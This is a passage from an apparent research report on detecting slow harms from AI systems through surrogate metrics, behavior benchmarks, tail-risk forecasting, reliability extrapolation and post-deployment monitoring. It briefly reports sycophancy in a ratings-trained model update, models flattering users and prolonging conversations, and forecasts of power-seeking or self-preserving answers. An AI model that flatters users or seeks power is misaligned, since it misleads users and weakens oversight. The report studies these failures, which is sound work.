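Pandora's effect grew without changing sign. In the other four cases, the worse service scored better on early measures. Facebook removed rules against clickbait, among others. Clickbait attracts clicks at once, but users may take months to conclude that a site is no longer worth visiting. At Bing, a team that counted searches could have mistaken people's extra effort for enthusiasm.

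In the notification and YouTube cases, a short test would have led the company to reject an improvement. AI developers could make the same mistake. If an assistant asked students to attempt a problem before it helped them, their satisfaction might fall in the first week even if they learned more by the end of the year.

The participants named two other situations in which reversals are more likely. Games that press players to spend can raise revenue at first but later lose those players. Pricing experiments can also mislead, for example when a travel company measures bookings before all customers have had time to book.

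### Which experiments run for a long time

Nobody knows how common sign reversals are, because platforms don't choose at random which experiments to continue. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad. They tend to reserve long-running holdouts, in which a comparison group goes without the change, for the most important launches. Since teams quickly end the obviously bad changes, long experiments provide more evidence about good changes than bad ones. On the other hand, if surprising reversals are more likely to be published, they will look more common than they are. The workshop's view that reversals are rare is therefore informed opinion, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

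Even rare forecasting errors can matter when a platform runs thousands of experiments. Netflix found no case in which the two-week forecast would have launched a change that was significantly worse at two months. But finding none in 200 independent experiments is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a platform running 10,000 experiments a year would have 150 such cases.

Two months is also short for the harms that concern AI researchers. Facebook's weaker ranking rules looked good after one month and bad after two years. The benefit of sending fewer notifications was clear after a year. A 63-day study might have recorded the early and late results as agreeing in both cases. Among the Chinese students who used AI for homework, those who had started at least two years earlier had the largest exam losses.

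Some evidence suggests that surrogates can work over longer periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares forecasts of an effect on a company's revenue with the effect measured over 18 months. After the first month, the two were indistinguishable. The surrogate index was also more useful than raw early revenue. Choosing which customers to target based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

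This result, like nearly all the platform evidence, concerns money or continued use. A person who becomes dependent on a chatbot keeps coming back, so a company that measures retention would count the harm as a success. An index could predict retention perfectly without measuring whether users are better off.

### User approval as a surrogate

AI developers often use people's approval of a model's replies as a surrogate for how much the model helps them. This can mislead developers when they decide whether to release a model. For example, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and released it after a favorable small trial, but the update was sycophantic.

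One plausible explanation is that the stability assumption failed. Ratings may track usefulness fairly well when nobody is trying to raise them. But training on ratings rewards any reply that people like, including flattery, which weakens the link between ratings and usefulness. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem on platforms. A company might notice that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and then send everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict later activity as it had before.

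The GPT-4o episode is weak evidence about slow harm, because OpenAI found the problem within days. A direct test for flattery might have caught it without a longer trial.

Sign reversals are clearer in experiments on AI use. The Turkish students with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice but worse on the exam, and the French adults enjoyed their daily conversations with AI but became lonelier. Forecasts based on practice scores or enjoyment would have had the wrong sign. The sign did not reverse in the Argentine experiment, where AI users with less education did better during the main task and slightly better afterward without AI.

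Accumulating harm is also hard to predict from any surrogate, because people keep using an assistant after the test ends, and measures from the first week cannot reflect the effect of what happens in week 30. Sigerson and colleagues note that any permanent change to a service violates the classical surrogacy assumptions for this reason. A forecast also needs an assumption about how later use will affect people, for example that each week does as much damage as the one before.

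### Benchmarks of model behavior

Researchers can score a model on behavior they expect to help or harm people, instead of asking whether users approve. This score is available before release, and a developer can't raise it just by pleasing users. It is a useful surrogate only if the behavior leads to the expected help or harm.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 809 measures of behavior. A language model played a teenage or adult user for six turns of conversation, and another model judged the replies. For example, one simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pressed, it supplied the whole essay. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed helpful behavior in 68.7% of the tests for it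 and avoided harmful behavior in 53.1% of the tests for it.

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations. The automated judge agreed with the majority of them in 83.3% of cases. The experts also made 33 assessments of whether the conversations properly tested a measure, answering yes in 20, unsure in 10 and no in 3.

This review checks whether the benchmark recognizes a behavior, but not whether the behavior harms anyone. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that they measure "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves." They add that their conversations cannot represent slower processes such as dependency or loss of skills. For example, a model that writes a student's essay fails the test, but the test cannot show whether this reduces learning because no student took part.

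*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. Real ChatGPT users wrote about a third of these, and the rest were rewritten from such messages. The study checked the models' replies for nine behaviors, including flattery, claims to have emotions, and attempts to prolong a conversation. Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8%, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

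They also checked whether the first reply predicts later ones, using 229 conversations of two to five turns. The ranking of models was similar (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order). Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th, and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in later turns. A ranking that shifts this much within five turns could shift further over months of use.

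Huang and colleagues write that a violation marks behavior that earlier research links to risk, "rather than a demonstrated harm to a user." They exclude long-term interaction from the benchmark's scope. So neither group has tested whether its scores predict how users fare later.

The British trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that whether short-run measures predict long-run effects will depend on the outcome. The warm versions would probably have broken more of the EUDAIMONIA rules. People who used them became more inclined to seek AI companionship, as a bad score would suggest, but their emotional health was no worse.

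To validate a benchmark, researchers could randomly assign people to models with different scores, follow them for months, and check whether users of the better-scoring models fare better. The researchers could make several versions of one model that differ only in the behavior of interest, as the British team did with warmth. Comparing existing models would be a weak test because they also differ in ability, style and much else, and with only ten of them, the correlation between score and outcome would have to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant.

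They could not validate every measure separately in this way. According to Sigerson and colleagues, estimating each measure's weight from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as there are measures, which would mean at least 809 for ImpactBench. Checking an existing score takes far fewer. The workshop participants thought that even one or a few long experiments could show a platform how well its index forecasts long-run effects. A developer could start with one behavior, such as doing students' work for them, and one outcome, such as their end-of-year exam results.

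## How far a short record can be extrapolated

Even if a developer could measure a long-run outcome directly, such as how well users solve problems without AI, a few weeks of data might reveal little about the next two years. The change so far may be too small to distinguish from chance. Any error in the estimated rate of change makes the forecast less accurate the further ahead it goes, and the rate itself may change.

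### Small early effects

Rismanchian and colleagues found that performance on supervised mathematics tests declined by 0.026 in log-odds per quarter. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a success rate of 70%, they are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. One quarter later they would be 0.821, which corresponds to a success rate of 69.5%, a fall of about half a percentage point.

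To look for a fall of that size, researchers could randomly assign people to use AI or go without it, then ask each person one question under supervision. If the success rate without AI stays at 70%, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets a 5% false-alarm rate for a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that one person's answer has no influence on another's.

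| Quarters of AI use | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5% | 110,000 |
| 4 | 67.8% | 6,800 |
| 11 | 63.7% | 870 |

The number of participants needed falls roughly with the square of the waiting time, so doubling the wait reduces it about fourfold. This relationship depends on the decline continuing at the same pace. If the decline stopped after the first quarter, researchers would need 110,000 people per group no matter how much longer they waited.

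Asking each person more questions helps only up to a point. If each person's answers correlate at 0.2, asking each person 20 questions would cut the number of people needed from 110,000 to about 26,000. No number of questions would bring it below about 22,000. Testing everyone before they use AI would help further, because researchers could then subtract stable differences between people.

A study with 1,000 people per group would have only about a 6% chance of finding a significant result after one quarter. The measured difference would have to be at least 4 points to be significant, which is seven times the true difference, and more than a fifth of significant results would be in the wrong direction. A null result would be almost as uninformative, because its margin of error would also be about 4 points.

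### Errors that grow with the forecast

A developer who does see a decline may want to project it. Suppose the developer takes *m* evenly spaced readings over a period *T* and fits a straight line to them. If each reading has independent random noise with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the line's value at time *t* is about

$$\text{SE}(t) \approx s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{12\,(t-T/2)^2}{m\,T^2}}$$

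The 1/*m* term comes from uncertainty about the average level. The other term comes from uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with distance from the middle of the record. At the end of the record (*t* = *T*), the standard error is 2*s*/√*m*. At ten times the length of the record (*t* = 10*T*), it is about 33*s*/√*m*, or about 16 times as large.

For example, a company might record its users' average score every day for 30 days, with day-to-day noise of 2 points, and fit a straight line to the scores. The standard error of the line would be 0.7 points at the end of the month and 12 points at ten months. If the line fell by half a point a month, the company would project a loss of 5 points at ten months, with a 95% margin of about 24 points either way.

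Lengthening the record reduces this error faster than adding people. Doubling the number of users would reduce the noise in each daily average and cut the ten-month error from 12 points to about 8.5, while a second month of readings would cut it to 4.

All these figures assume that the trend is a straight line and that the noise is unrelated from one day to the next. A holiday or an exam week would break the second assumption, and the real error would then be larger than the formula gives.

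### Hazards that may rise

Some harms are events, such as a user becoming unable to do a job without an AI system. If 3,000 people use the system for a month and none of them suffers the event, the developer has no trend to project but can still estimate an upper limit on the risk.

The *cumulative hazard*, *H*, is the hazard rate added up over time. The chance that one user gets through the period unharmed is $e^{-H}$, and the chance that *N* independent users all do is $e^{-NH}$. The chance for all *N* users falls to 5% when *NH* is about 3, so if none of 3,000 users is harmed in the first month, the 95% upper bound on that month's cumulative hazard is 3/3,000, or 0.001.

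To extend the bound to two years, the developer needs to know how the hazard rate changes. Reliability engineers often use the Weibull model, in which

$$H(t) = \left(\frac{t}{b}\right)^k$$

where *b* sets the time scale and *k* the shape. The hazard rate stays constant if *k* is 1, rises in proportion to time if *k* is 2, and rises with the square of time if *k* is 3. If *k* is below 1, it falls. Going from one month to 24 multiplies the cumulative hazard by $24^k$, whatever the value of *b*. The largest chance of harm within two years that fits the data is therefore $1-e^{-0.001\times 24^k}$.

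The table gives that figure for three tests in which nobody is harmed:

| Shape *k* | 3,000 users for 1 month | 18,000 users for 1 month | 3,000 users for 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 44% | 9% | 1.6% |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 6% |

The two larger tests each cover 18,000 user-months of use. They are equally informative if the hazard rate is constant, but the longer test is far better if the rate rises.

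Adding users lowers the bound for any given *k* but provides no evidence about *k* itself. The chance of seeing no harm in the first month depends only on that month's cumulative hazard, which can be small for any value of *k*. With three million unharmed users, the bound would fall to 1.4% for *k* = 3 but would still be nearly 100% for *k* = 5.

If some users do suffer harm, the timing of the cases gives some indication of *k*. With a constant hazard, about half of the cases in the month should occur in its first half. With *k* = 2, about a quarter should, and with *k* = 3, about an eighth. But 20 cases would give only a rough estimate of *k*. An estimate of 2 would have a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 2.9. Multiplying the first month's hazard by $24^k$ across that interval gives projections ranging from a fifth of all users harmed within two years to practically all of them.

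With thousands of cases the estimate would be precise, but only for the first month. The Weibull model assumes that *k* stays the same throughout, and a process that starts in month six would break that assumption without affecting the data from month one. An example is the AI agent that remembered a user's favorite cosmetics brand for 30 sessions, then lost it when its summary reached a word limit. Testers can detect such a process by observing for longer, or predict it if they know its cause, such as the word limit.

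The extrapolation also depends on the unit used to measure an AI system's life. Hong and colleagues suggest counting uses, calls to the model or miles driven instead of calendar time. If people use an assistant eight times in the first month and then every day, two years contain about 88 times as many uses as the first month. Even with a constant hazard per use, the upper bound would then be about 8% instead of 2.4%.

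### Why a falling failure rate can mislead

The monthly rate of harm among users not yet harmed can fall over the first year even if nobody's own risk changes, so a developer who sees it fall might wrongly conclude that the danger is passing. Suppose that one user in ten is vulnerable, with a 20% chance of harm each month, and the rest have a 1% chance. The rate starts at 2.9% and falls to about 1.2% after a year, because most of the vulnerable users have already been harmed. It would still fall if everyone's risk rose by half over the year.

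Researchers have run into this problem with AI agents, which succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is the case of *k* = 1, and it gives each agent a half-life. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, it should complete 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes.

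Later analyses fitted the Weibull model and found *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, which seemed to show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves cannot support this conclusion, however precisely researchers measure them. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard appear to fall even if it rises within every task.

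Running each task more than once can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within tasks, two attempts at a task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at tasks twice as long. If *k* is 2, the matching tasks should be only 1.4 times as long. Zhao applied this test to data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found signs of a rising hazard. In pairs of runs made at different times, the evidence favored *k* above 1 for all five leading models in an older data set and three of five in a newer one. But when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence favored *k* above 1 for none of ten models in the newer set.

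The method also assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. To check this, Zhao gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains of arithmetic steps and ran each chain eight times at each of two lengths. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap at twice these lengths.

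A study of slow harms would make the equivalent mistake if it compared people who have used AI for a month with different people who have used it for two years, and treated the results as two points in one person's history. Researchers can avoid this by following the same people over time.

The shape of a decline can also vary widely in tests of agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared possible curves for 36 combinations of model and task, using 10,664 runs. Steady geometric decay, in which every step carries the same risk of failure, fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, performance fell off at a threshold, and strong models stayed almost perfect until the task reached a critical length. A tester who stopped just short of that length would have recorded no decline to extrapolate.

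### The limit on proving reliability by testing

Engineers had to extrapolate from short records long before chatbots existed. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much testing would justify such a claim about software.

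They assumed a constant hazard rate and an observer who starts out treating every possible rate as equally plausible. If the software has then run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. It would need to have run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

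The paper acknowledges that its starting assumption is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a new program. It therefore works out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing, that the software had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the observer would have to start out believing the chance was 46%, so the test would contribute almost nothing.

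In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered testing many copies at once. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. This reduction depends on a constant hazard rate, and they note that a changing rate would require even more testing.

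Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a military-style command and control system. After its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run between failures. After the 130th, the ratio had risen to about 70. In other large systems they cite, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

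Fast simulation has since made much longer tests practical. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by the same two researchers, argues that this shifts the doubt to whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. It also argues that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because the available evidence differs from system to system.

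These limits apply to extremely small risks. A developer who only wants to show that fewer than one user in 100 suffers a particular harm within six months can do so by following 300 users for that long, provided none of them suffers it.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A tester can learn more from a safe result by measuring how close it came to being unsafe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict failures too rare to appear in an evaluation. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying if someone sends the same prompt again. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, *p*.

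Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate *p* for each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of *S*, the share of prompts that score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, and extend it to rarer prompts.

Among *n* prompts, the highest score should be near the one that a share 1/*n* of prompts exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

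$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a line, since the upper tails of many kinds of distribution come close to this form.

Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and that the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast would be:

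| Number of prompts | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.43 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | −0.93 | 7.9% |

A developer could therefore expect a serious weakness among 100,000 prompts without having seen a single harmful reply.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the share rose to 86%.

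The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

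They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when none of the test instructions made the bad answer the more likely one, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

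Forecasting was harder with real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to messages from actual chatbot users that a data set had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of more than 60.

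They trace the errors to several causes. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so it partly reflects noise. The tail may also curve, and if it bends toward higher scores, the forecast will be too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the evaluation contains no prompts of some rare kind, because the fitted line then can't account for them. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. An evaluation of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

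Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst results fall closer to the line. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third while barely changing the model. The method requires a large set of scored examples of the relevant kinds of prompt, so it would not prepare a model for a danger that nobody had sampled.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method, but under easier conditions. The researchers took 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings, and randomly assigned 30% of the resulting prompts to the evaluation set and the rest to the deployment set. Most requests would therefore have had wordings in both sets, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

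### Extrapolating to later times

A service receives more prompts the longer it runs, but a forecast for more prompts is equivalent to a forecast for later months only if the prompts in month 12 come from the same distribution as those in month one and the model responds to them in the same way. Jones and colleagues assume this, but they point out that data from a small trial release cannot account for changes over time and that attackers may adapt to the model.

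Under that assumption, the worst of 1,000 prompts is informative about the worst of 100,000 because both come from the same tail. This inference fails when harm accumulates. A conversation in month 12 may involve an agent whose notes have been altered over a year, or a person who has relied on its advice for a year. Testers won't find such a conversation in month one, however many they collect, so even a very accurate forecast of the worst of a billion first conversations wouldn't help them predict anyone's three-hundredth.

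Comparing ordinary conversations from different months might not reveal the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount in their extremes. As few as two prompts in a million can account for the difference. If continued use pushed a few vulnerable people's prompts into that rare group, the average conversation would hardly change.

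The method could still help with slow harm if testers applied it to long histories. They could generate 1,000 histories of 200 sessions each, measure how close the agent came to failing at the end of each one, and use those measurements to forecast the worst result in 100,000 such histories. The forecast would cover more histories than they tested, but still only histories of 200 sessions.

### When prior knowledge narrows the range

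In the Weibull example, the chance of harm within two years could be anywhere up to nearly 100% because *k* could take any value. If researchers had good reason to think that *k* was between 1 and 1.5, the upper bound would be between 2.4% and 11%. They would need a basis for that range other than the quiet first month.

The best basis for extrapolating from a short record is an understanding of how the harm arises. For a steady memory leak, or an agent's summary that is growing toward its word limit, testers can calculate well in advance when to expect trouble. The calculation does not show how many facts the agent will lose once the summary reaches its limit.

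Long records from similar products can also help. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten earlier AI models with no sign of a particular slow harm, the chance that the next model causes it would be one in 12. Littlewood and Strigini consider such figures optimistic, because they assume that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The ten earlier models must also have been in use long enough for the harm to appear, which is difficult when developers replace models within months.

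Researchers sometimes have evidence that a harm cannot happen. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini recommend separately assessing the probability that a system is free of a given fault, which they consider especially useful for systems with long lives. If engineers are 90% sure that an assistant stores nothing between sessions, there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever fail because of corrupted stored notes. This bound does not depend on *k* and holds for any length of use. However, it covers only that mechanism, and harm could still build up through what users remember from earlier sessions.

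Formal proofs can support such a judgment, but a proof applies to a description of the system, which the real system may not match. A careful development process provides weaker support, because developers seldom record how often careful processes fail.

Researchers don't yet know enough about how people lose skills to fix *k*. Lack of practice is a plausible mechanism, but researchers haven't measured the curve for people who use AI every day. Until they do, a developer who projects a few months of results to two years should report the forecast for several values of *k*, so that readers can see how much of it comes from the data and how much from the assumed shape of the curve.

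## Watching for slow harm during deployment

Forecasts from a few weeks of data depend heavily on assumptions, so someone has to keep measuring after release. The four tools for this are long-running holdouts, staggered rollouts, scheduled withdrawal tests, and fixed tasks repeated against a frozen baseline. Suppose a company with 200 software developers, in 40 teams of five, is introducing a coding agent. It wants to track over the next two years whether its code is becoming harder to change and whether its developers are losing the ability to work without the agent.

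### Comparing teams with and without the agent

The company could randomly choose four teams to go without the agent for 24 months. Comparing them with the other teams would show the agent's whole effect on anything the company measures, including effects nobody predicted. But with 20 developers in this holdout and 180 outside it, the company could reliably detect only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, even if teammates' results were unrelated. The comparison also weakens if the groups share code, because a held-out team may have to work with a library that the agent wrote.

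In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the tool, but at a randomly chosen time. The other 36 teams could start in four groups of nine, in months 0, 3, 6 and 9. Just before the third group starts, the company would have teams with six months of use, three months of use and none, all in the same season and with the same deadlines. It could then separate the effect of longer use from anything else that changed that year.

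After month 9, all 36 teams have the agent, so comparing them shows only the effect of having started up to nine months earlier. If the harm levels off after a year of use, the early and late groups will eventually look the same even though both are worse off, and only a comparison with the holdout can reveal the harm.

### Testing people without the agent

In a scheduled withdrawal test, each developer could spend 90 minutes every three months finding a fault and making a small change without AI. The company needs a score from before the rollout and a supply of equally difficult tasks, which it should assign at random so that an easy set doesn't look like an improvement. It should also reward good work, to rule out impatience as the cause of a low score, and retest some developers after two weeks without AI, to rule out a temporary loss of skill.

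Frequent testing can change the result because the tests give developers practice. A company could test a random half of its developers only once a year and check whether that half does worse than the half it tests every quarter. People who leave also distort the average, so the company should follow individuals instead of comparing one year's staff with the next.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) analyzes a related choice mathematically. In its model, keeping a worker involved in a task that AI does better lowers output now but preserves the worker's skill for when the AI fails. The paper mentions that employers already do this through measures such as AI-free settings and a minimum number of cases handled without AI. But workers can take their skills to another employer, so a company may not get the full return on preserving them. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining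 Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) adds that productivity targets leave little time for such measures, and that competing tools without them will look faster.

### Repeating the same tasks

To learn whether the code has become harder to change, the company can save a copy of it before the rollout, along with the original agent and its settings. Every three months, it gives both the original agent and the current one the same tasks on the old and new code. After a year, the share of tasks completed might be:

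| | Code from before the rollout | Code after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60% | 52% |
| Current agent | 75% | 70% |

If a company only ever tested its current agent on its current code, it would see success rise from 60% to 70%. The invented figures in the top row show that the code has become harder to work on, and that the switch to a better agent hid this.

Reliably detecting an eight-point fall takes about 600 independent runs on each version of the code, which is practical with agents but not with people. The tasks must also make sense on both versions, and they may leak into the training data of later models. The comparison can't continue if the provider withdraws the original model, so it is safer to use a model whose weights the company can store. Some of the eight points may come from the program's ordinary growth. Running the same comparison on the held-out teams'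 projects would help to estimate how much.

The company's full schedule could look like this:

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the rollout | Each developer's score without AI, copies of the code and the agent, and a year of past repair times |
| Every week | Average time to fix a fault, changes undone within 30 days, tests left failing, and each team's AI use and model version |
| Every three months | Withdrawal tests, and the fixed tasks with both agents on both versions of the code |
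| After 12 and 24 months | The difference between the holdout and the other teams on every measure, and who has left |

### What a holdout costs

Sigerson and colleagues list two main drawbacks of long experiments: engineers have to maintain two versions of a product, and some users go without the benefit of the better one. If the agent saves each developer four hours a week, keeping 20 developers from using it for two years of 46 working weeks each loses 7,360 hours, or about four years of one person's work. The withdrawal tests would take at most another 1,200 hours a year.

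If the other 180 developers each lost one hour a week, the company would lose 8,280 hours a year. Avoiding one year of that loss would make up for the hours lost to the holdout, but a holdout this small might not detect it.

In medicine, patients in a holdout group, who are treated without the AI tool, may be worse off. At the detection rates in the randomized colonoscopy trial that favored AI, withholding the tool from 1,000 patients would leave about 144 more of them with no adenoma found. Another trial found no benefit, and the case for a holdout is strongest while it is unclear whether the tool helps. A hospital could set an end date in advance and a rule for stopping early if the benefit becomes clear. It could instead give every patient the tool and test doctors' unassisted skill on recorded procedures.

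### Deciding when a bad run is more than chance

Suppose the company's average repair time has been 20 hours, with a standard deviation of 4 hours from week to week. If the true average suddenly rises to 22 hours, a shift of half a standard deviation, no single week will look unusual. The *cumulative sum* or CUSUM rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

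$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations above the baseline. Subtracting the allowance *k* every week keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The score starts at zero, cannot fall below it, and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold *h*. With *k* = 0.25 and four weekly readings of 0.6, −0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the score would be 0.35, 0, 0.65 and 0.70.

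The best *k* for detecting a sudden shift of known size is half the shift, or 0.25 here. Setting *h* to about 8.6 then gives an average of one false alarm per 1,000 weeks and an average delay of about 31 weeks after the shift. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay in the worst case. A common shortcut estimates the delay as the natural logarithm of 1,000 divided by half the square of the shift. This gives 55 weeks, but the shortcut is accurate only when false alarms are far rarer.

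A rule that looked at each week separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 208 weeks. The company could shorten the delay in other ways:

- If it accepted a false alarm every 100 weeks, the delay would fall to about 15 weeks.
- If it averaged four times as many independent repairs each week, the same two-hour rise would be a full standard deviation, and the delay would fall to about 10 weeks.

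These figures assume that the weekly readings are independent and that the company knows its baseline exactly. A baseline averaged over 12 weeks has a standard error of 0.29 standard deviations, which is larger than *k*, so an error in the baseline could cause repeated false alarms or hide a real shift. The company should also expect about one false alarm a year if it tracks 20 unrelated measures that each average one per 1,000 weeks.

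Researchers already apply CUSUM to AI systems. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that used it on recordings for detecting COVID-19. The study added up a measure of how much newer data differed from older data. This method can give a warning before anyone knows the true diagnoses, but a change in the recordings is not evidence that patients or doctors are worse off.

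An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes this point about a related method, Bayesian change-point detection, which estimates when a change happened but not where in the system it happened. The company would still need its fixed tasks and withdrawal tests to learn whether the code, the developers or something else had changed.

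### Gradual drift and moving baselines

Slow harm usually begins as a gradual drift rather than a sudden shift. If repair times worsened by 0.01 standard deviations a week, they would take 50 weeks to reach the same half a standard deviation. For the first 25 weeks, the average reading would be below *k*, so the score would tend to fall back toward zero. The alarm would come after roughly a year on average, and by then the full two-hour loss would have occurred. At a fifth of that speed, the drift would take 125 weeks to reach *k*. A smaller *k* suits slow drift better, but the company would have to raise *h* to keep false alarms rare.

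Updating the baseline can hide the drift completely. Suppose the company compares each week with the average of the previous 12. With a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a week, the latest reading would be only 0.065 above that average, far below *k*. After four years, repair times would have worsened by about two standard deviations, but the gap would still be 0.065.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. If a developer accepts any new version that scores no more than two points below the last, ten releases in a row could each lose one point and pass, for a total loss of ten points.

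A fixed limit avoids this problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor the difference between groups in how often a model decides in their favor. CUSUM adds up any excess above 0.11 and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A steady difference of 0.13 would trigger an alarm at the sixth reading, however gradually it had developed. The method was tested on 30 simulated readings for each model, not on drift in a working system.

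But a frozen baseline can become outdated for harmless reasons. If the company takes on harder projects, repairs will take longer even if the agent has done no damage. The company can account for this by using the weekly difference between the holdout and the other teams as $x_t$, because harder projects should affect both groups.

### Warning signs from ecology

Some lakes and fisheries withstand pressure for years and then collapse. Ecologists have found theoretical reasons to expect that a system close to such a tipping point will recover more slowly from small disturbances, which they call *critical slowing down*. A simple model is

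$$d_{t+1} = \varphi\,d_t + e_t \qquad \text{Variance of } d = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

where *d* is the distance from the normal level, φ is the share of it that remains a week later, and *e* is new random variation with variance σ². If φ is 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 3 weeks. If φ is 0.9, it takes about 22 weeks, and the variance is about four times as large. An observer can therefore look for readings that vary more widely, or that increasingly resemble the previous week's, without knowing what is driving the change.

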